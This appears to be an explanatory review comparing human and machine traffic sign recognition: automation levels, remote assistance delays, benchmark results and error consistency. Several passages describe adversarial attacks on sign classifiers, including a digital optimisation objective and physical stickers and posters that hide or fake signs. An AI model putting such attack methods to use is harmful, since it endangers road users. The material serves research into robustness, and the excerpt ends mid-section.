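# Combining human and machine perception in safety-critical recognition, with traffic signs as the main case

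## The recognition task and the ways people and machines share it

Traffic sign recognition means finding road signs in a camera image, identifying each one, and passing the result to a driver or to the software that steers and brakes. It is a safety-critical recognition task, meaning that someone's safety depends on a correct identification, as it does when a radiologist reads a scan or a screener checks a bag. Drivers read signs unaided until carmakers began to fit cameras behind the windscreen. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen use cameras to recognize signs.

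A person and an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) tend to fail on different signs, so combining their judgements could in principle be more accurate than relying on the better of the two alone. Researchers call this complementarity. The difference in mistakes matters most for altered signs, which are real signs whose appearance has been changed by damage, dirt, stickers, light or an attacker. Whether the combination is more accurate on the road depends on how the two judgements are combined and how long this takes, because the car may reach the sign before there is an answer.

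### From camera frame to braking

A car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph (56 km/h, or 15.6 metres per second), and its camera delivers perhaps thirty frames a second. The software first has to detect the sign by marking out the part of the frame where it appears. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe this as colour processing followed by the selection of regions of interest. Most current systems use neural networks for it. Some, such as YOLO, locate and label objects in one fast pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then examine each one, which is slower but has a reputation for accuracy.

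Classification identifies the sign in an image patch. *Rogue Signs* (2018) used an older arrangement in which a geometric method searched each video frame for circles, and a neural network then determined whether the cropped patch was a traffic sign and, if so, which one. If the detector misses a sign, the classifier never receives the patch and cannot identify the sign.

A single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links patches across successive frames and holds a result for a short time, typically under three seconds. Wang and colleagues found that production cars commonly have a longer memory as well, which stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. A car that spends a minute in a queue just short of a stop sign still has the sign in memory when the queue moves.

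The system may also compare its reading with a map database, which Carlton and Eshete list among the things that could assist recognition. A map that records a stop sign at a junction can support a doubtful reading or reveal that the camera has missed the sign. But road crews move signs and put up temporary ones, so the map can be out of date, and a conflict between map and camera does not show which is wrong.

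The recognition result appears as a dashboard symbol in a car with little automation and triggers a braking command in a highly automated one. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared the car in this example needs about 41 metres. If the software classifies the sign as "stop" 60 metres before the line, 19 metres remain, or 1.2 seconds, before braking has to begin. If it can read the sign from 100 metres, the margin grows to 3.8 seconds. Any human contribution during the approach has to fit into that margin, unless the car slows down early.

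### What a classifier's probability means

To a computer the patch is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural classifier multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs agree as far as possible with labels that people supplied. The last layer produces one score, z, for every class on the list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

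p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

If the scores are 6 for "stop", 3 for "give way" and 1 for "no entry", the probabilities are 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent, and the system classifies the patch as a stop sign.

Scores of 1, −2 and −4 give the same percentages because softmax uses only the differences between scores. An image patch that doesn't closely resemble any listed class can therefore get the same 94.7 per cent as a clear photograph of a stop sign. The probabilities must also add up to one over the classes that the designers listed, so an advertisement or a sign from another country has all its probability divided among those classes, and one of them may get nearly all of it.

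Engineers can check whether a classifier's stated confidence is accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence. But this is an average over the images tested, and it may not hold for other kinds of images, especially those an attacker has altered to raise the confidence. This is a problem for deferral rules, under which the machine decides some cases and passes the others to a person. If the rule is based on confidence, the machine's confident mistakes never reach the person.

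### Degraded images, adversarial examples and unfamiliar signs

Blur, noise, low contrast, distance and bad weather degrade images by reducing the information in them, without anyone intending to deceive. They usually make recognition harder for a person looking at the same scene too, though not necessarily to the same extent, and driving closer often helps both the person and the machine.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong, though people usually still read it correctly. The picture may be sharp and well lit. *Rogue Signs* describes the attacker's goal as producing signs that look harmless to people but that the recognition system misclassifies. A stop sign with a random sticker on it is altered but not an adversarial example, even if the classifier happens to fail on it.

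Some signs, such as a new design or a hand-painted board at roadworks, appear in no training set. The classifier fails on these even when the image is perfect and nobody has tampered with the sign, because the right answer is not among its categories. A closer look or a sharper camera would not help. A person who has never seen the sign can often work out its meaning from the words on it and the surroundings.

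A human second reader is most useful where the causes of difficulty differ between the person and the machine. Researchers test this by measuring error consistency, which is how much more often two observers err on the same images than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Adversarial examples come in a digital and a physical form. In a digital attack the attacker edits the image file. Starting from an image x, the attacker searches for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

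size(δ) + c × loss(f(x + δ), t)

Here f is the classifier, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants, the loss is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's output approaches t, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. For this attack, *Rogue Signs* assumes that the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights (the white-box setting). The attacker can then compute how changing each pixel affects the score and adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice.

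A physical attack happens on or near the sign. The attacker puts up a printed pattern and cannot edit the camera image directly, so the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Wang and colleagues describe sticker patches on a genuine sign and posters that cover or imitate a whole sign. Hiding attacks stop the system from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks make it detect a sign that is not there. Carmakers keep their software closed, so a realistic attacker works in a black-box setting, where he designs the pattern against a publicly available model and hopes that it also works on the car.

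The car's memory for signs makes it much harder to hide a sign than to make a false one appear. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments, and each attack had an independent 50 per cent chance at each, hiding would work in about 0.1 per cent of approaches and appearing in 99.9 per cent. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real chances are not independent and the gap will usually be smaller, but hiding is still harder.

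### Where a person can stand

People contribute to recognition long before the drive. Carlton and Eshete list data scientists who gather and clean the images, engineers who train the models, and testers who look for defects. The people who label images also belong in this group. They all have weeks or months to work and don't have to make decisions in real time. But they have to foresee problems, and a wrong label or a missing class reaches every vehicle that runs the software.

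The level of automation determines who has to watch the road during the drive. The common scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, three of which matter here.

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver supervises throughout and takes over immediately when necessary. UN rules on such driver assistance likewise leave responsibility with the driver. A driver who reads the stop sign himself can respond at any time while it is in view, but one who waits to see whether the car brakes has much less time. Comfortable braking from 35 mph should start about 41 metres before the line, and emergency braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 20 metres. Between those two points, the driver has 1.3 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and press the pedal.

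At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not watch but must respond when the system asks them to intervene. The usual example is automated lane keeping, which performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. SAE International requires a response "in a timely manner" but doesn't specify a number of seconds. For sign reading, the more serious gap is that the request depends on the system detecting a problem. If the system misreads a sign without detecting the error, it issues no request, and the person has no duty to catch the mistake.

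At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, within its permitted area and conditions, by bringing the car to a safe stop. Everyone inside is a passenger. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A designer could still have the car ask a passenger, for example, whether the sign ahead is a stop sign. In the moving car of the example, the passenger would have the same 1.2 seconds, minus any time needed to look up from a phone. In a stopped car the passenger could take longer, but traffic waiting behind would limit the time. SAE's definition gives a passenger no role in operating the vehicle, so the design cannot rely on getting an answer.

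A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. How long the assistant has to answer depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that the lack of a reply should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Waymo wrote to the senator in a letter of the same date that its cars' requests for help are not designed for real-time collision avoidance, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. These are the companies' own accounts of their designs.

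Reviewers examine an event after it has happened and have days or months to do so. The US National Transportation Safety Board published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its first account of a driverless car that passed a stopped school bus, fifty days after the incident. Review can change the software for later journeys but can't affect the journey under review.

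### The human bottleneck

A human bottleneck exists when the pace at which people answer a system's requests limits the system's speed or safety. Comparing how long the car can wait for an answer with how long the answer takes shows whether there is one. The time an answer takes is the sum of the signal's travel time in both directions, the wait for a free person, and the time that person needs to read the request, decide and answer.

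Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds". If the wait is five seconds, for illustration, a car travelling at 35 mph covers 78 metres in that time. It needs another 41 metres to brake comfortably, so it has to send the request about 119 metres before the line. In the example, the software first read the sign at 60 metres, which left 1.2 seconds before the car had to start braking, so the advice would arrive almost four seconds too late.

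Signal travel accounts for little of this. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across companies. The car travels less than five metres during two trips of 150 milliseconds. It could travel much farther while waiting for a free agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which can only work if few cars need an answer at the same moment. Ten seconds in a queue would add 156 metres.

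A car that brakes to wait for a late answer loses speed, and its unexpected stop can endanger the traffic behind, but driving on without another plan is also unsafe. Designers can avoid this choice by giving the car an acceptable action that doesn't depend on the answer. This is fairly easy for a doubtful stop sign, because the car can stop, look again and go on. It is harder for a speed sign that might read 30 or 80 on a fast road, where sudden braking is itself a hazard.

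A prompt answer can still be wrong. In the case the NTSB described from Austin in January 2026, the Waymo car stopped and then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

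## Benchmark tests of people and algorithms on photographed traffic signs

People misread traffic signs even in still photographs, where researchers can count the mistakes and compare them with a machine's. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) made the first systematic comparison in *Man vs. Computer*, using the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of 51,840 images in 43 classes. One of the programs they tested was slightly more accurate than their best human subject.

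### The German benchmark and its human subjects

The images come from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded on German roads in 2010. As a car approaches a sign, the camera films it many times, first as a patch a few pixels wide and later as a large, often blurred picture. Stallkamp and colleagues kept thirty evenly spaced images of each of 1,728 physical signs. They put all thirty images of a sign in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a program could have scored well by recognising particular signs from the training data.

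The selection rules made the test easier than recognizing signs while driving. The researchers dropped any sign with fewer than thirty frames, or less than 1.2 seconds of footage at 25 frames a second. They also dropped classes with fewer than nine signs. Of the 70 classes in the original footage, 43 remained.

The test set has 12,630 images. In the first human experiment, 32 people classified about 400 images each, with exactly one person per image. They saw each clipped sign at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with extra contrast, then clicked a button for its class. Some people may have received harder images than others, so in a second experiment one person classified the entire test set over several sessions. The researchers chose the person who did best among eight candidates on a fixed set of 500 images. This trial also served as practice, so the gap between this person and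 the average may reflect training as well as ability.

The winning program was a committee of convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for small patterns and combine them layer by layer into larger ones. Its designers trained the networks on five versions of each image, the original and four with adjusted contrast, and pooled the networks' outputs. The committee classified 99.46 per cent of the test images correctly, while the best person scored 99.22 per cent and the average person 98.84 per cent. The next-best program, a single network, scored 98.31 per cent, and a simple linear classifier scored 95.68 per cent. The committee made about 68 mistakes, the best person 99, the 32 people together 147, and the single network 213.

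The committee's lead over the best person is about 30 images, as many as the collection holds of one physical sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found the lead statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats each image as a separate trial, and thirty pictures of the same sign in the same light are not independent. The evidence for its lead over the average person is stronger. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, write that researchers commonly cite this result as the first time machine learning beat people at a complex vision task, with half the human error rate. That ratio is right for the average person, but the committee made about 70 per cent as many mistakes as the best person.

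### Different mistakes on the same signs

The overall scores hide a split between types of sign. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Sign group | Committee of networks | Best person | Average person | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 |
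| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 |
| Unique shape or design | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 |

The committee's whole lead over the best person comes from speed-limit signs. These make up about a third of the images, and the person made roughly 70 mistakes on them, compared with roughly 22 for the committee. On all other signs, the person made about 28 mistakes and the committee about 46.

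People mostly confused one speed limit with another when the image was too small to tell the digits apart. Most of their other mistakes were on danger signs with similar outlines. For example, they mistook the exclamation mark on the general danger sign for a traffic light, and a winding road for a leaping deer.

The committee's largest single source of error was a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which accounted for more than 15 per cent of its mistakes. Overexposure had bleached most of the sign's yellow centre in about half of the thirty images, and the committee misclassified those. People seldom have trouble with this class because no other sign has that shape. The committee also misclassified a few signs with reflections or graffiti, and two images in which a faulty annotation had left the sign off-centre, all of which people find easy.

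Image size also affected people and programs differently. The best person made no mistakes on images larger than 45 pixels, and the average person made none above 75. The programs improved as images got larger but lost accuracy on the largest ones, possibly because a sign close to a moving car is blurred or appears double. In these data, a person always identified the sign correctly once it was close enough, but on the road, waiting for a closer view uses up braking distance. The committee read distant digits better but could still fail on a sign that filled its input.

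A perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and the committee's would fail only on images that both misread. But the two sets of mistakes are small, at 68 and 99, and are concentrated on a handful of physical signs. Cases with graffiti are too rare to estimate an error rate for altered signs.

Participants had an easier task than drivers in some ways, with enlarged and sharpened views, no stated time limit and no car to drive. But they saw only one cropped image at a time, without the junction, the road or the earlier frames that a driver would use, and they weren't used to the camera's artefacts. The scores therefore don't measure how often drivers misread signs, and it is hard to guess whether drivers would do better or worse.

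### The same sign in another country's design

Every test image in the German benchmark showed a design that the programs had trained on. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß examined the effect of slightly changing the drawing on a sign without changing its meaning in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021). They used 24 prohibitory and warning signs in three designs: the current Austrian one, the current German one, and a proposed Austrian one that its designer had made easier for people to read.

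No photographs of the proposed signs existed, so the researchers pasted the pictograms onto photographed Austrian signs, added noise, blur and rain patterns, and lowered the resolution. They distorted each design in the same way, so the three sets of images differed only in their pictograms. They trained 108 networks and tested each one on the design it was trained on and on the others. The results below are for a type of network that had scored 99.66 per cent on the German benchmark, the best score the researchers knew of at the time.

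| Training design | Test design | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 98.89 |
| Proposed Austrian | Proposed Austrian | 98.68 |
| German | German | 98.85 |
| Current Austrian | German | 83.94 |
| German | Current Austrian | 82.03 |
| Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | 80.18 |
| German | Proposed Austrian | 77.35 |
| Proposed Austrian | German | 75.33 |

When networks were tested on the sign design they had trained on, their accuracy did not differ significantly between designs. On an unfamiliar design, it fell by 15 to 23 percentage points. A few sign classes caused most of the drop. Networks trained on German signs recognised the current Austrian sign banning trucks with trailers in only 1.13 per cent of cases, and often mistook it for the sign banning all trucks. The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only part of it.

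To find out why, Maletzky and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to each answer. The networks relied on whatever detail separated the 24 classes. For the Austrian warning about wrong-way drivers, two cars at the bottom of the pictogram were enough, and the oncoming car and the arrow had almost no influence. A network that depends on one such detail fails when a designer redraws it. The researchers caution that the maps only suggest an explanation, which further experiments would have to confirm.

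They assume that an Austrian driver understands a German sign at first sight, which is plausible, but they did not test people. Their images are also partly artificial, and they trained each network on only one design, whereas a carmaker would normally use signs from many countries. The drop is best read as a warning about new or redrawn signs, not as an estimate of how cars perform when they cross the border.

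### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Broader training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged sign collections from around the world into 454 categories and about 1.27 million images, including artificially varied copies. In one experiment, they removed the German benchmark and all other images from its region, trained 19 models on the rest, and tested them on the German signs. The models got between 90 and 95 per cent right. Even the best made about fifteen times as many mistakes as the network that scored 99.66 per cent after training on German signs, although the longer list of categories may explain part of the gap.

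When the training data covered all regions, a standard network from the 2010s (ResNet50) scored 92.6 per cent on the worldwide test images and the best purely visual network scored 94.3. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, did slightly better. CLIP scored 95.3 per cent, and LLaVA scored 97.0 when its training included a description of each sign's usual setting and rule. These scores are lower than those of 2012 because the test has ten times as many categories and many designs for the same rule.

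Accuracy was lower for signs with few training examples and for small images. In categories with fewer than 40 test images, ResNet50 classified 83.8 per cent correctly and CLIP 92.9 per cent. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, ResNet50 scored 87.7 per cent and CLIP 93.1 per cent. CLIP's training on text seems to help most with rare signs, though Zhao and colleagues point out that the models also differ in architecture and original training data.

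Without special training on signs, the vision-language models identified only 7 to 18 per cent of the images. These were older, openly available models, so the result is weak evidence of how the most capable systems of 2026 would perform. LLaVA was also slow. On a powerful desktop graphics card it classified 8 images a second, while ResNet50 classified 434. The car in the earlier example has 1.2 seconds before it must brake. Its camera delivers 36 frames in that time, of which LLaVA could process about nine.

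Some signs cannot be understood from their category alone. A Chinese lane panel, for example, may show six lanes, each with its own arrows, and restrict one of them to buses at certain hours. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026), in *SignReasoner*, collected 195 complex signs of this kind and asked vision-language models to describe them. Human judges accepted a description only if it covered every element and its function correctly. The best model without special training had 78 billion parameters and passed on 68 per cent of the signs. After training on 726 annotated signs, a model less than a tenth of that size passed on 80 per cent. The images were cropped and did not show the surrounding scene.

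None of these newer tests includes a score for people, so they show how machines have improved on harder signs but can't update the human side of the 2012 comparison. Wang, Lin and Zhao used people only to mark the answers, and Zhao and colleagues compared their models only with one another. Testing drivers on the Chinese panels would be especially useful, since a panel with six lanes and opening hours is not easy for a person to read from a moving car either.

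### From a benchmark score to the road

A network that scores above 99 per cent on the German benchmark can tell 43 familiar designs apart in daylight, once a detector has supplied a cropped image of the sign. Signs that the detector misses do not count as mistakes. The benchmark also covers only a fraction of German signs; Sielemann and colleagues generated artificial images for 211, including some signs introduced only in 2020. It contains no deliberate attacks, which can make accuracy far lower.

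The benchmark measures accuracy per image, but a car has to identify each sign correctly. Tracking a sign across frames can correct an isolated mistake, so accuracy per sign may be higher than accuracy per image. This works only if the mistakes are scattered. The committee misread half of the thirty images of one overexposed right-of-way sign, which would be practically impossible if its errors were independent at a rate of 0.54 per cent per image. The light on that sign caused the errors and persisted from frame to frame. Averaging more frames offers little protection in such a case, but a person who notices the diamond shape would get it right.

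An accuracy figure also does not distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Stallkamp and colleagues gave every misclassification the same weight. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) instead assigns each possible confusion among the 43 classes a severity of 0, 1 or 2. Reading a 30 sign as 20 rates 1, and reading it as 50 rates 2. Reading an 80 sign as 30 also rates 2, so underestimating a limit can be rated as severe as overestimating one. More than 70 per cent of the best person's mistakes involved speed limits, and their danger would have depended on which number the person clicked.

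## Laboratory experiments with degraded and adversarial images

The German benchmark contains too few damaged signs to show how people and programs compare on degraded images. Vision laboratories have studied this with photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Researchers blur a picture or add noise to it by a known amount, then test people and networks on it. The accuracy percentages don't apply to traffic signs, which are flat, standardised and made to be legible. But the experiments show which kinds of damage affect people and networks differently, and whether the two fail on the same pictures.

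### The early human lead under blur and noise

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared how well people and three neural networks sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They recruited 15 people online and discarded the answers of one who scored 8 per cent on clear pictures. Participants first studied 25 labelled examples of each breed and could look at them again during the test. They worked at their own pace and spent a median of six seconds on each clear picture. The degraded pictures had either blur with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels or noise with a standard deviation of 40 to 200 brightness levels, on a scale that normally has 256.

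Participants first saw each picture in its most altered version. If they got the breed wrong, they later saw a milder version, and so on down to the clear original. A correct answer also counted for all the milder versions, which saved time but gave lucky guesses extra weight. The networks went through the same procedure.

People got 92.9 per cent of the clear images right, roughly the same as the networks, but were much more accurate than the networks on distorted images. Retraining the networks on blurred or noisy images narrowed the gap, but people were still much more accurate. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, while noise reduced the networks' accuracy faster.

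Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, gave people far less time. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to interrupt further processing in the brain. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers chose the short exposure to make the comparison fairer, because their networks process an image in a single pass, while the brain can go back over what it has seen.

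One test changed the brightness of each pixel by a random amount, up to a tenth of the full range in either direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Observer | No noise | Mild noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

VGG-16, the best of the three networks, was nine percentage points more accurate than people on images without noise, but 31 points less accurate on images with noise. Only five people took part, one of them an author, though each classified 1,280 images. When the noise was at least six times as strong, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as "bottle".

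Other changes made less difference. Without colour, the networks lost 4.8 percentage points on average and people lost 1.9, a drop that was not statistically significant. At 1 per cent of normal contrast, people were guessing, but VGG-16 still identified 17.5 per cent of images correctly, nearly three times the chance rate.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the tests to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials, with five or six people in most experiments. People and networks did about equally well on pictures in greyscale or with swapped colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and on two distortions of the wave patterns that make up an image. Their lead was larger for noise, blur, rotation, filters that keep only the fine detail, and "eidolons", which imitate how things look in the corner of the eye.

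### Training on one kind of damage

In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training could remove the human lead. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but often failed on the others. The clearest case involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other.

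Training on more kinds of image did not solve this. The researchers trained two networks, each on eight kinds of image that included only one of the two kinds of noise. The networks did well on everything they had trained on, but got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the missing noise. Chance was about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent. There were no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

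Dodge and Karam's retrained networks had done worse than people even on the kinds of damage they trained on. Differences in training data and viewing time could explain why the 2018 study found otherwise. Dodge and Karam used only 250 dog photographs for retraining, while the networks in the 2018 study learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million labelled photographs. Dodge and Karam's participants could also look at each image for as long as they wanted, whereas those in the 2018 study had 200 milliseconds. The 2018 result therefore shows that a well-trained network does better than a person's first glance when the kind of damage is familiar, but not that it would do better than a person who looked carefully.

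Carmakers can manage fog, rain and motion blur because engineers can photograph or simulate these conditions and add them to the training data. A person's help is more valuable when an image is degraded in a way that nobody thought to include in that data.

### How larger training sets reduced the lead

By 2021 the best networks had caught up on most of these tests. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. The people again saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than people on twelve of the sets. The most accurate, Noisy Student, had trained on 300 million images and averaged 82.9 per cent. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 73.3 per cent after training on 14 million images, also above the human average.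 The amount of training data had a bigger effect than the type of network.

The human average leaves out conditions in which people scored below 20 per cent, because comparing a network with people who are guessing reveals little about how they see. This somewhat favours people in the comparison. For example, the average excludes results at 1 per cent contrast, where VGG-16 outperformed people.

People remained ahead on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For cue-conflict images, the researchers counted the shape as the correct answer. People rely on shape more than most networks do, so this scoring explains part of their lead on those images. The scoring does suit traffic signs, because a sign's meaning does not change with its texture. A stop sign covered in moss, for example,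 keeps its eight corners.

The more strongly the researchers trained networks to resist adversarial examples, the worse the networks coped with ordinary degradation. Turning the image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 per cent. An engineer who hardens a sign reader against attackers should therefore test it again with blur and noise.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Large networks are trained on web images that include many blurred and noisy pictures, so blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another pastes unrelated image patches over the object, and a third cuts the picture into bent vertical strips. Each distortion has five levels of strength.

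Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these images into 16 categories. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had another two seconds to answer, and could earn a bonus for good scores. The researchers also tested 58 vision models and, on a smaller sample, the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best human participants, even though the distortions were new and people saw each image for more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments.

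This is the strongest evidence against a general human advantage on unfamiliar damage, but the size of any gap depends on the experiment's design. Li and colleagues set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a particular vision transformer could only guess, so different levels could change the averages. The models also varied far more on these images than on older tests, so a car's sign reader wouldn't necessarily do as well as the best of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their results are weak evidence about the general-purpose systems of 2026.

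Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the 2021 human data and found that strong blur still favours people. They first had to make the distortions comparable, since there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of contrast loss. They gave each of 65 conditions a difficulty score based on how much it affected people:

score = (mean on distorted images − mean on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images

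Each condition's score is based on people's mean accuracy, converted to log-odds so that differences near 100 per cent aren't compressed. A more negative score indicates a harder condition. The models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest images, but people were often more accurate under heavy blur, even in a comparison that included vision-language models. In the hardest conditions, people also did no better than guessing.

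The human data come from four people per condition, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, so a longer look might increase their lead. Blur removes fine detail but leaves the broad shape and layout, which may be why people cope with it better, though the accuracy figures alone cannot establish the cause.

People may also be better at recognising what is wrong with an image. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can identify the type of distortion in an image, instead of the object. Three people voting together recognised every case of Gaussian blur and rotation. They identified the distortion in 83.3 per cent of images that denoising software had smoothed too much, while the models averaged 26.2 per cent. But people got only 37.5 per cent right on white noise and 25 per cent on excessive colour. These percentages are rough because the human test used 256 images for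 27 distortions, fewer than ten each on average. A person who notices that a camera image looks wrong could still be useful when the machine reports high confidence.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two observers with the same score may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency. They used Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong:

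kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For observers with accuracies p and q, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a person gets 90 per cent of the pictures right and a network 80 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If the observed agreement is 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 pictures, both fail on five, compared with the two expected by chance.

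Kappa is 0 when the two observers' mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures, and negative when they share fewer mistakes than expected by chance. In the example, kappa can't exceed 0.62 because the network makes at least ten mistakes on pictures that the person gets right.

The researchers compared ten people with standard networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks made largely the same mistakes as each other despite being built differently, and these mistakes differed from people's.

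The same kappas can illustrate the possible value of a second reader. If two observers were each 90 per cent accurate, both would fail on 7.4 per cent of pictures if they were two networks, 4.0 per cent if they were two people, and 1.6 per cent if they were a person and a network. These percentages are only an illustration, since the kappas come from unusual images on which accuracy was lower. They also count only the pictures that both observers get wrong, so a team must know which observer to believe when the two disagree to benefit from the difference.

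The 2021 experiments showed that more accurate networks don't necessarily make more human-like mistakes. The table gives results from Geirhos and colleagues, averaged over the 17 sets of images.

| Network | Training images | Correct (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
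| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

For a safety team, Noisy Student looks like a better partner than CLIP because it is more accurate and its mistakes overlap less with a person's. Scientists who want a model of human vision would prefer CLIP, since its mistakes are the most like people's. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for error consistency, the measure of this overlap, and concludes that it is not stable enough to separate one model from another, although the gap between people and machines is probably real.

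Xu and colleagues likewise found that no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Of the model types they compared, vision-language models made the most consistently human-like mistakes. If carmakers use vision-language models to read signs, a human second reader may catch fewer of the models' mistakes than the older results suggest.

### Whether adversarial images sway people

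People usually still read an adversarial example correctly, but researchers disagree about whether the attacker's change influences them at all.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images altered to fool neural networks can also fool people who see them only briefly. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, reasoning that a pattern that fools many networks might also fool people. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough to be visible on a screen. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

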